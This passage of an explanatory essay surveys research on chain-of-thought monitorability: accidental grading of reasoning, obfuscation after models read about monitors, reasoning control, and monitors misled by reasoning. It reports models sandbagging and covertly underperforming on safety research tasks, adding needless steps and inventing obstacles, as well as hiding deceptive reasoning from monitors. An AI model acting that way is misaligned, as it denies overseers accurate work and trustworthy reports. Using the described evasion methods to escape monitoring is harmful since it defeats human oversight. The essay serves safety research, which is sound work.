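Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model that picks D after reading the professor's note might have picked D anyway. Let P₀ be the rate at which it picks D without the note and P₁ the rate with it. The share of D answers that must be due to the note is at least

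(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

In an example from the paper, a model without the note guesses at random and picks D 25% of the time. With the note, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. The note raises the rate by 60 percentage points, so the minimum share is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. If the monitor flags 60% of these answers, the adjusted true-positive rate is 0.60 / 0.71, or 0.85. A monitor that flags 71% or more gets the full score of 1.

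The true-negative rate has two parts, one for each version of the input, and Guan and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two. With invented rates of 0.99 without the note and 0.95 with it, the mean is 0.97, and g-mean² is 0.85 × 0.97, or 0.82. In both cases the monitor is told that the note was present, so it can't score well just by noticing the note.

The adjustment makes the test lenient. In this example, the note caused about 94% of the D answers, although researchers who saw only the two rates could not know that. A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a perfect sensitivity score. In process tests, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of the known methods, since it may have used one and made an arithmetic mistake. These tests therefore have no reliable negatives, so Guan and colleagues set the true-negative rate to 1.

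### Can the score detect pressure on the reasoning?

Guan and colleagues checked whether their tests would detect a model that had learned to obscure its reasoning. They trained models about the size of o4-mini using OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning with an added reward.

One run rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. The score fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. Partway through, the length stabilized but the score kept falling, and some chains of thought were just a single filler word, such as "Weasel".

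The other run penalized the model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Of the 13 evaluations, only the one with impossible coding tasks declined, and only slightly. The researchers suspect the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training.

The general reward resembles a leak that made a model's reasoning vaguer overall, which the tests detect easily. The narrow penalty is more like an exposed grader that penalized one kind of thought. Such a change would barely affect an average over many tests. If one evaluation out of 13 dropped from 0.90 to 0.60, the average would fall by only 0.02.

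The score also moves for other reasons. Guan and colleagues followed two frontier training runs, and in the one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the score fell noticeably in the middle of training. The changes in both runs largely tracked the length of the reasoning. A decline of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from these changes.

### A rare thought could disappear unnoticed

Redwood Research's main objection is based on this weakness. In its review, Redwood accepts that OpenAI's evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, but describes a scenario consistent with the same evidence.

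Suppose that in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the exposed grader, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for goals of its own. The grader gives those episodes a lower score and otherwise ignores the reasoning. The share of all episodes in which the reasoning changes the reward is then

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 15 in a million. (The review prints 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high.) In a run of 10 million episodes, the grader would score 150,000 and penalize 150 of them for mentioning the goal. Over the run, the model might learn to stop mentioning it, while everything else in its reasoning stayed the same.

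Neither of OpenAI's checks would detect this. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so comparing graders cannot reveal a disagreement in one episode per thousand. The monitorability score would not change either, because its tests measure whether a monitor can recognize cheating, sabotage or the influence of a hint, and the model would still reveal those as openly as before.

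Redwood Research also considers a more diffuse effect, in which the reasoning shifts the grader's score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. It expects that such an effect would probably lower the monitorability score if it were strong enough to be dangerous. Pressure concentrated on a rare thought is harder to detect because the tests don't cover that thought.

Redwood Research thinks the model's chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, so monitoring could still stop many harmful actions. But the developer would lose evidence that the model has bad goals in the first place. The developer might then unknowingly release a subtly misaligned model, or train a successor on that model's outputs.

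OpenAI may already know that nothing like this happened. If staff or automated monitors reviewed enough episodes, they would probably notice explicit statements of such goals, even at a rate of one in a thousand. OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Milder thoughts, only loosely related to seeking power, might have gone unnoticed.

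### How much pressure is too much?

The share of exposed episodes does not settle whether a leak did harm. A grader may see the reasoning and ignore it, and a small share of a huge training run can still be a great many episodes. Redwood Research's estimate of the dose multiplies three quantities:

dose = N × q × s

Here N is the number of episodes in the run, q is the share scored by an exposed grader, and s is how strongly the reasoning affects that grader's score relative to other factors. The result is roughly how many episodes scored on the reasoning alone would have the same effect. This assumes that a weak influence over many episodes adds up to the same change as a strong influence over few, as the policy gradient formula predicts for small updates. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but adds that the teams who train frontier models probably know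 much more about it.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, q is 0.015. The comparison between graders does not rule out an s of about 0.01, so q × s could be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would mean that up to 1.5 billion were affected. The rare thought would involve a tenth of those, or up to 150 million. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but keeps it secret for commercial reasons. The exposed share for Anthropic's models is public and, at up to 5.1%, larger than OpenAI's, but the dose cannot be calculated without N and s.

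Even with all three numbers, nobody could say whether the exposure was harmful without knowing how much exposure it takes to change a model's reasoning. Published experiments are a poor guide because they train smaller models for much less time. Redwood Research thinks that even a fraction of OpenAI's run as small as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ may involve more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how fast monitorability declines.

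The damage from a leak also depends on how training is set up. If training penalizes drift from a reference model, as in the lie-detector experiments, more training does not always do more damage. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). Suppose that mentioning a goal lowers the reward by one point in the 1.5% of episodes with an exposed grader, and that the model can't tell which episodes those are. Mentioning the goal then lowers the reward by 0.015 points on average, so with enough training, the frequency of such mentions settles at about exp(−0.015 / β) times its original value and falls no further. At β = 0.1 the model would still make 86% of them, at β = 0.01 it would make 22%, and at β = 0.001 practically none.

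OpenAI tried to measure directly how much exposure is harmful. It ran several experiments in which graders put pressure on some property of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and found that various amounts of training did not change that property much. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. For the properties OpenAI tested, this answers the objection about scale, and Redwood Research finds it compelling.

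But different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds. A model shows some degree of confidence in nearly every episode, so each one provides a little information about what the grader prefers. A rare admission gives the training algorithm far fewer examples to learn from, which should slow the change. Guan and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their narrow penalty had little effect on topics that rarely came up, although they tried only one such run and did not vary the settings. However, a model seldom needs to make the admission to do its task, so nothing else in the reward encourages it to keep doing so, which could speed the change up. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments with properties of this kind.

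Anthropic has some evidence of how much effort it takes to get past a monitor, though it comes from rewriting transcripts, not from training. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The experiment doesn't show how many training episodes would have the same effect as one attempt or 50.

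Redwood Research still mostly agrees with OpenAI, despite how much is unknown. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the concern that the leak would otherwise have added about deploying the models, and that there is perhaps a 3% chance the leak taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying. OpenAI's tests would probably have caught the most damaging effects, and current models are not capable enough for their misalignment to be directly catastrophic. The reviewer also suggests that other influences, such as training on earlier models' outputs, may well have affected the reasoning more than this small amount of accidental grading did.

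This judgement relies on OpenAI's good faith. After Redwood Research complained that the draft left out crucial information, OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions in the final version, but several claims there still rest on evidence OpenAI has not shared. According to the review, a reader who assumed that OpenAI would report only favourable results should find the case "absolutely not convincing".

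## How signals weaken when nobody trains against them

Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI's accidental grading had affected its models' reasoning less than other influences, such as training on earlier models' outputs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 make this plausible. A model's reasoning can become less informative because its developer trains it on answers, because it was exposed to text about monitors, or because it can do more without writing out its reasoning. A developer who fully follows the withholding rule still faces these indirect pressures.

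### Spillover from training on outputs

The withholding rule allows developers to penalize a model's output as much as they like. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that such penalties can also remove signs of the penalized behavior from the model's reasoning.

One cause is that the same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers. A model that learns not to mention something in its answers may generalize and stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

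The other cause is that the reasoning comes first and influences the answer. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer key and mentions it in its reasoning in half of its attempts. In those attempts, 60% of the answers also mention the key, compared with 20% in the rest. A grader that reads only the answer gives 0 if the key is mentioned and 1 if it isn't. Attempts with the key in the reasoning score 0.4 on average and the others score 0.8. The overall average is 0.6, so the two groups have average advantages of −0.2 and 0.2. The training algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so the model learns to leave the key out of its reasoning, even though the grader never reads that reasoning.

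The study tested a remedy for each cause. The first uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so that the two don't share weights. The second applies the penalty only to the output tokens, to stop it from reaching the reasoning through the update, while the task reward still applies to every token. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. The second remedy requires a reward that the developer can split into task and penalty parts, which is difficult if a preference model gives the whole answer a single score.

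Hiding the reasoning from the grader, as OpenAI does in the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment, does not prevent either kind of spillover. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that obfuscation learned from output supervision can also carry over to tasks the model was not trained on.

### Reading about monitors

Language models learn from text that now includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether learning about this monitoring could change a model's reasoning without any reward or penalty.

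The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents as if they were ordinary text. The first set of documents taught the model to hide known product defects from customers. The researchers then trained one copy of the resulting model on more documents of the same kind, and another on documents about a monitor that examines chains of thought for signs of deception, where detection leads to shutdown. Both copies were trained on the same total number of documents, none of which contained an example of a chain of thought.

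The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as shares of all its responses. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Documents read | Deceptive and flagged | Deceptive and not flagged | Share of deceptive responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More about hiding defects | 44.7% | 1.7% | 96% |
| About the monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% | 32% |

The version that had read about the monitor deceived customers somewhat less often, but the monitor missed most of that deception. Undetected deception rose in all eight models that Haskins and colleagues tested.

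Written reasoning still helped the monitor-aware version deceive customers, which it did in only 16.6% of responses when its reasoning was switched off. But the content of that reasoning changed. A second model judged whether each chain of thought could have been written in a case with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the chains from the monitor-unaware version, but for only 38.4% of those from the monitor-aware version, which often wrote in general terms about what to share with the customer.

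The effect was smaller on a harder task, in which the model had to construct a complete command for stealing login credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where gpt-oss-120b carried out the theft, compared with 22.5% on other turns, where it merely dropped unnecessary mentions of the plan. This fits the argument that reasoning is harder to hide when the task requires it.

A model that knows about a monitor can also learn to evade it faster when training penalizes the reasoning that the monitor flags. Haskins and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b this way on programming problems with a loophole, and the monitor-aware version learned undetected reward hacking about 40% faster than the control.

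A commenter on the study proposed a more innocent explanation. The documents included an instruction for the model not to confirm internal information to outsiders, and a model that believes outsiders read its reasoning might follow that instruction there too. Probing its activations could help show whether it was still using the information about the defect. Either explanation, though, has the same consequence for a developer who relies on the monitor.

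Haskins and colleagues say their result shows that this can happen, but they do not claim that it is likely in today's models. They trained their models on data with a much higher concentration of material about monitoring than ordinary training data would have, and they used a simpler monitor than the best ones in use. Some of the effect may also come from the model learning to avoid a topic without inferring that it is being watched.

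### Control over the chain of thought

The models with the most control over their reasoning hid it best. Haskins and colleagues measured this control by testing how well models followed instructions such as reasoning entirely in the third person. Across the eight models, its correlation with the drop in detection was 0.80, or 0.90 without the instructions that only changed letters, such as writing in capitals. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a model needs both a reason to hide its thoughts and the ability to reshape them.

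The instructions came from CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tests that OpenAI and several universities published in March 2026. A typical test asks a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Models were bad at this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

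Most of the 13 models tested controlled their reasoning less than 10% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Press accounts disagree about the highest score, with The Decoder giving 36.1% and Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* giving about 15.4%. Even 36.1% is below the range of 37.8% to 69.3% that The Decoder gives for the same models' control over their final output.

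The study also found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the result is correct, cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. Longer reasoning and harder tasks also lowered it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised control by at most four percentage points. OpenAI considered these results good news because the training that improves reasoning also seemed to make models worse at disguising it.

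Six months later, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of its chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control over the reasoning, which at first sight contradicts the March study.

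The two findings concern different kinds of training. The March result comes from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, which give the model no credit for following instructions about how to write. The November study covered OpenAI's own models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and companies also reward commercial models for following users' instructions. Practice at following instructions in its output could make a model better at following them in its reasoning, and training on text from earlier models could pass that ability on. No public study has tested either explanation separately, and in September OpenAI was still investigating why control had increased and whether it could reverse the change in future runs.

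Length may explain part of the fall that the March study found. Reinforcement learning often lengthens a model's reasoning, and longer reasoning is harder to control. Length can't explain Astra's rise in the same way, because the system card compares chains of thought of similar length.

*Astra is hard to monitor* also raises the possibility that Anthropic's models once had unusually high control over their reasoning because it had been accidentally graded. A little exposure does not always have this effect. GPT-5.4 Thinking was one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI had accidentally shown to a grader, yet it controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters.

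A model's control over its reasoning is only a proxy for monitorability, because a model that can reshape its reasoning may not do so. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

### Doing more without writing

The November study's other proxy is how well a model performs without a chain of thought. A model that can plan a theft in its activations never has to write the plan down, so it has no written plan to hide. OpenAI found that the ability to work without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity in the base model (the network after it has learned to predict text) and with some changes to the architecture.

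Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log perplexity = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the models assign to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40%, and then to more than about 45%. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that also points to a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what models built from it can do without written reasoning.

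This pressure is especially hard to avoid because OpenAI's main measure of progress in training base models is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Even a developer that takes a monitor out of the reward can hardly stop making its models better at predicting text.

A model's architecture matters because, as Korbak and colleagues argue, an ordinary transformer has to pass a long calculation through the written text. With recurrent depth, information can pass through some layers repeatedly before the model writes the next token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* says this seems to make models more capable, but also lets them do more thinking between written tokens. GPT-6 Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the effect on the model's monitorability has been minimal.

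A developer can sometimes get the same performance from a smaller model that reasons at length as from a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but, as Inc. Russia notes, needs more computation to answer. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to prefer shorter reasoning.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI tested one monitor that saw only the chain of thought, one that saw only the actions, and a full-context monitor that saw both, which is how OpenAI normally monitors the model.

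Astra writes less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves less to monitor. But the full-context monitor also did significantly worse on Astra for most output lengths, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the whole decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the losses were concentrated in tests of destructive actions, secret side tasks and health questions, where a model might have reason to withhold its reasoning. Some other tests showed almost no change.

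These results came from tests in which OpenAI did not encourage the model to hide anything. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, especially when it was doing something wrong. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no chain of thought, only tool calls. OpenAI also instructed Astra to sandbag, or do badly on a test on purpose, without letting the monitor notice. Astra succeeded, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model sandbagging.

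Astra did not seem able to hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task, a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics found the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this with the example of a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook but can still write down train schedules, which help him without giving him away. A model might likewise work out the harmless parts of a plan in writing and keep the incriminating part in its activations.

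Nobody knows exactly how much Astra can do in its activations alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra can complete mathematics tasks that take humans about 30 minutes. The post's prediction, based on the model's general ability, was five to nine minutes. AISI warned that its estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen the problems in training.

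OpenAI staff ran into a related problem with Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that the model had been adding needless steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most sessions, the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Staff noticed the problem from the quality of the work. In a matched test, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when researchers presented a coding task as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. An OpenAI researcher thought the model might find the safety tasks dubious and be reluctant to refuse openly.

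OpenAI says that most of the evasion occurred when researchers had asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags. But if those flags depend partly on the chain of thought, Astra may have drawn fewer because it misbehaved less or because it revealed less. Its lower monitorability makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Monitors that read Astra's actions still worked well, which limits the danger from misbehaviour that leaves a visible trace.

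OpenAI attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, and denies that direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes to the architecture caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that ability alone explains such a large departure from the trend, and suggests that pretraining data about monitoring may have contributed, as in Haskins and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI could test this by training another copy without such data, but that would be extremely expensive at this scale. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

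### When ordinary training helps

Early in training, reinforcement learning often makes reasoning more informative rather than less. Some researchers have called this a "free gift" because nobody was training for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examines when it happens.

They trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The training data came from mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or combinations of these. Most tests planted a hint in the question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had influenced the answer. The table shows the average gains across both models in g-mean², which is the monitor's true-positive rate multiplied by its true-negative rate.

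| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, although part of this may be noise. The early gain is measured from the starting score to the highest score in the first 300 steps, so random fluctuations alone would make it positive. The results also depended on the training data. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning on code questions much less monitorable. After training on the other three kinds of data, 600 more steps on instruction following raised the larger model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57.

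Performance and monitorability rose together in some domains and moved in opposite directions in others, so improved task performance does not fully explain the gains in monitorability. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the reasoning. A model that pays more attention to the prompt may mention a planted hint more often, which would raise its score on these tests, but it would not necessarily be more likely to reveal an intention that didn't come from the prompt.

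The study also used short runs and models far smaller than Astra. Its results are compatible with the decline in Astra's monitorability if training improves monitorability early on and other influences later outweigh that gain.

Other evidence on current models depends on what researchers measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rated whether a reader could understand the reasoning and whether it contained the steps needed to reach the answer. Five reasoning models scored very highly on both when they solved hard problems correctly, but such problems involve nothing a model would need to conceal. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that some models trained on outcomes, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were much more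 legible, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make reasoning illegible.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Even if training doesn't target a model's reasoning, showing that reasoning to a monitor can make the monitor miss more violations. In a simulated security exercise, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of episodes in which GPT-6 Astra committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

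This is the opposite of Baker and colleagues' result, where access to the reasoning cut GPT-4o's misses from 40% to 5%. In the AISI test, the monitor caught 81% of violations without access to the reasoning and only 49% with it. The extra text must have persuaded, confused or distracted it in many cases that it would otherwise have flagged.

The system card does not give the number of records or an explanation. AISI notes a risk of correlated failures, since models from the same family may share blind spots. A monitor from another developer might therefore have done better, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

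One plausible explanation is that the reasoning contained excuses. Baker and colleagues had already found two misses in which GPT-4o identified the trick and then accepted it as legitimate. A 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Exame also describes, shows how such excuses can arise without any pressure on the reasoning. Researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Such arguments could mislead a monitor that checks whether the reasoning supports the action.

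Reasoning that omits a hint can still be useful. Exame cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint were judged faithful by other measures.

The danger is greatest when the actions alone are ambiguous. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. When the actions do reveal the violation, a developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises a flag. In the AISI test, this would have caught at least 81% of violations, but it would also have produced the false alarms from both runs.

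### Training for informative reasoning without a monitor

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse this kind of weakening by rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Their method uses no monitor or labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no particular detector to evade.

For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The algorithm then asks how probable each output is after its own chain of thought, compared with its average probability after all the chains for that prompt:

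r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log mean p(o | x, z′)]

Here x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought that led to output o, and |o| is the number of tokens in o. The mean is over all sampled chains z′, including z.

Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, the mean is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If every chain is so vague that the output is equally likely after each, the reward is log 1, or 0. The method caps the reward for chains that are already informative so training focuses on the least informative ones.

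On its own, this reward could encourage a model to develop a private code. For example, the model might begin its reasoning with "well" whenever it was about to cheat, which would be highly informative but useless to a monitor that didn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training may change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings.

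The researchers first tested the method on a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises while evading a monitor. They counted a solution as a cheat if it passed the tests shown to the model but failed others they had kept hidden.

| Model | Cheats | Honest solutions | Cheats flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
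| The same reward, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit in place, unflagged cheats fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 attempts. Much of this drop came from the model switching to kinds of reasoning that already led it to correct code, and the cheats that remained were easier to detect. Without the limit, the model cheated even less, but most of its attempts failed and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

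Anwar and colleagues also reproduced the model from Haskins and colleagues that had read about a monitor. After training with the limit, the model's denials of known defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the share of those denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Denials that the monitor missed therefore fell from about 34% of the relevant cases to under 2%.

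Recovery was less complete for a copy of gpt-oss-120b whose reasoning had become less informative when researchers rewarded brevity. On one set of science questions, the new training restored 56% of the lost monitorability, as judged by another model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On a broader set of questions it restored 42%, and on competition mathematics 24%. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for the last two results.

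The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor and a probe were used to predict from partial reasoning whether the model would respond safely. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, and the probe's rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so 50% is no better than chance.

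This training falls outside the withholding rule because no monitor or probe contributes to the reward. But it puts direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has committed to avoiding. A model trained this way might learn to produce informative reasoning most of the time while keeping the ability to conceal a few important thoughts. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can rule this out. In their test on science questions, the new training did not meaningfully increase the model's control over its reasoning after they adjusted for length. They have not yet tried the method on a stronger model whose monitorability declined during ordinary training, as Astra's did.

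## What happens when developers choose which training runs to keep

A developer can change what its models' reasoning looks like without training on that reasoning, by producing several models and keeping those with the best monitor or probe readings. The withholding rule permits this selection. Some researchers see it as a weaker form of the pressure that training on the readings would apply. Others think testing a finished model is fundamentally different from training on the test, and that developers should do much more of this testing.

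### Episodes, checkpoints, runs and recipes

The effect of selection on the weights depends on what the developer selects. Suppose a model writes many attempts at a task and the developer fine-tunes it only on those that a monitor passes. Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and let R(x) be 1 if the monitor passes x and 0 if it flags it. Each passed text moves the weights in the direction that makes that text more probable, so the average update is

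Σ P(x) R(x) ∇ log P(x) = ∇ Σ P(x) R(x)

The sum on the right is the probability that an attempt passes the monitor. The developer never wrote a reward function, but the average update is the same as if passing attempts had received a reward of 1 and failing attempts 0. Filtering episodes therefore counts as direct pressure, even though it looks like data cleaning.

When a developer discards a whole run, they delete its weights and start again from weights that no monitor reading has influenced. If they change only the random seed, the failed run's reading doesn't influence any update in the next run. The same is true if they choose between training recipes that they wrote before seeing any readings. But if a bad reading prompts someone to write a new recipe, information from the monitor reaches training through that person.

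Choosing among checkpoints falls between choosing among finished runs and training on the monitor directly. A developer might test a model after every thousand updates and, whenever the monitor flags it, return to the last good checkpoint and continue with a different seed. Over 100,000 updates, the developer makes a hundred such decisions, each of which affects all later training. A developer who tested after every update and undid the bad ones would be running a slow training algorithm that optimizes for passing the monitor. Neighbouring checkpoints also have nearly the same weights, so restarting from just before the flags appeared may produce much the same model without the flags.

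Selecting checkpoints can still prevent a lot of misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated ones. It reports that in open-weight models this usually develops late, after 75–100% of the task learning has taken place, so stopping earlier can avoid most of the misalignment with little loss of task performance. The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so they slowed its training instead, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They estimate that choosing among checkpoints would have avoided 95–100%, but this is an extrapolation from the open-weight models.

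### Saving the test for the end

A March 2025 post on an alignment forum defends run selection with an example. A developer has a list of training recipes, 10% of which produce aligned models, and an alignment test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, in the sense that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour in weight space that is also misaligned but passes.

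If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, a model that would have been detectably misaligned will probably become undetectably misaligned instead. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10% are aligned, the same share as without the test.

Suppose the developer instead tests each model only after training, discards it if it fails, and picks another training recipe at random. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce aligned models, 9 of which pass, and 90 produce misaligned models, 9 of which also pass. Half of the 18 passing models are aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions, whereas the 10% figure for training on the test is a judgement about what gradient descent would probably do.

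An analogy for this, from the same argument, is giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If the giver stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, they will probably find a French speaker. But if a poster announces the sentence and the prize beforehand, the first passer-by with a phone can look up the answer.

Even in the favourable version, misaligned models that pass the test make up 9% of all runs but 50% of the models the developer keeps. The developer has never trained a model to hide misalignment, yet every misaligned model it keeps is one that the test missed. It may therefore learn nothing more about these models by running the same test again.

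### When developers learn from failures

Real developers study why a run failed and change the next one, rather than drawing recipes at random. They also often look for the best possible score, while the example requires only a pass. These differences are acknowledged in the original argument, but its claim is that choosing models by a validation score still involves enough trial and error to be much safer than gradient descent.

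The example can be extended to show how much depends on this point. The original argument does not include the following calculation. Start again with 100 runs, in which 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass and the test catches 81 misaligned ones. The developer now revises the 81 failed recipes until all of them produce models that pass. If a share *a* of the revisions truly fix the problem and the rest merely get around the test, the share of aligned models among all those that pass is

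(9 + 81a) / 99

The calculation leaves out the one aligned model that failed.

| Share of revisions that truly work | Aligned share of the models that pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 91% |

Revising failed training recipes beats blind resampling only if more than half of the revisions are real fixes. If none are, the developer gets the same result as training on the test, even though no gradient depended on a monitor or probe reading. If all are, the developer ends up with far more aligned models than blind resampling could provide.

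The developer cannot determine *a* from the test, since every revised recipe now passes. The value of *a* depends on what the developer changes. Suppose a monitor flags a run because the model planned to edit its unit tests. Locking the test files prevents that cheat whether or not the model mentions it. Replacing fine-tuning examples that talk about tests may only stop the model from mentioning its plan. Both changes could improve the monitor's results by the same amount.

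### How much a choice can convey

Choosing one of 20 runs conveys at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits, and *k* pass-or-fail rounds convey at most *k* bits.

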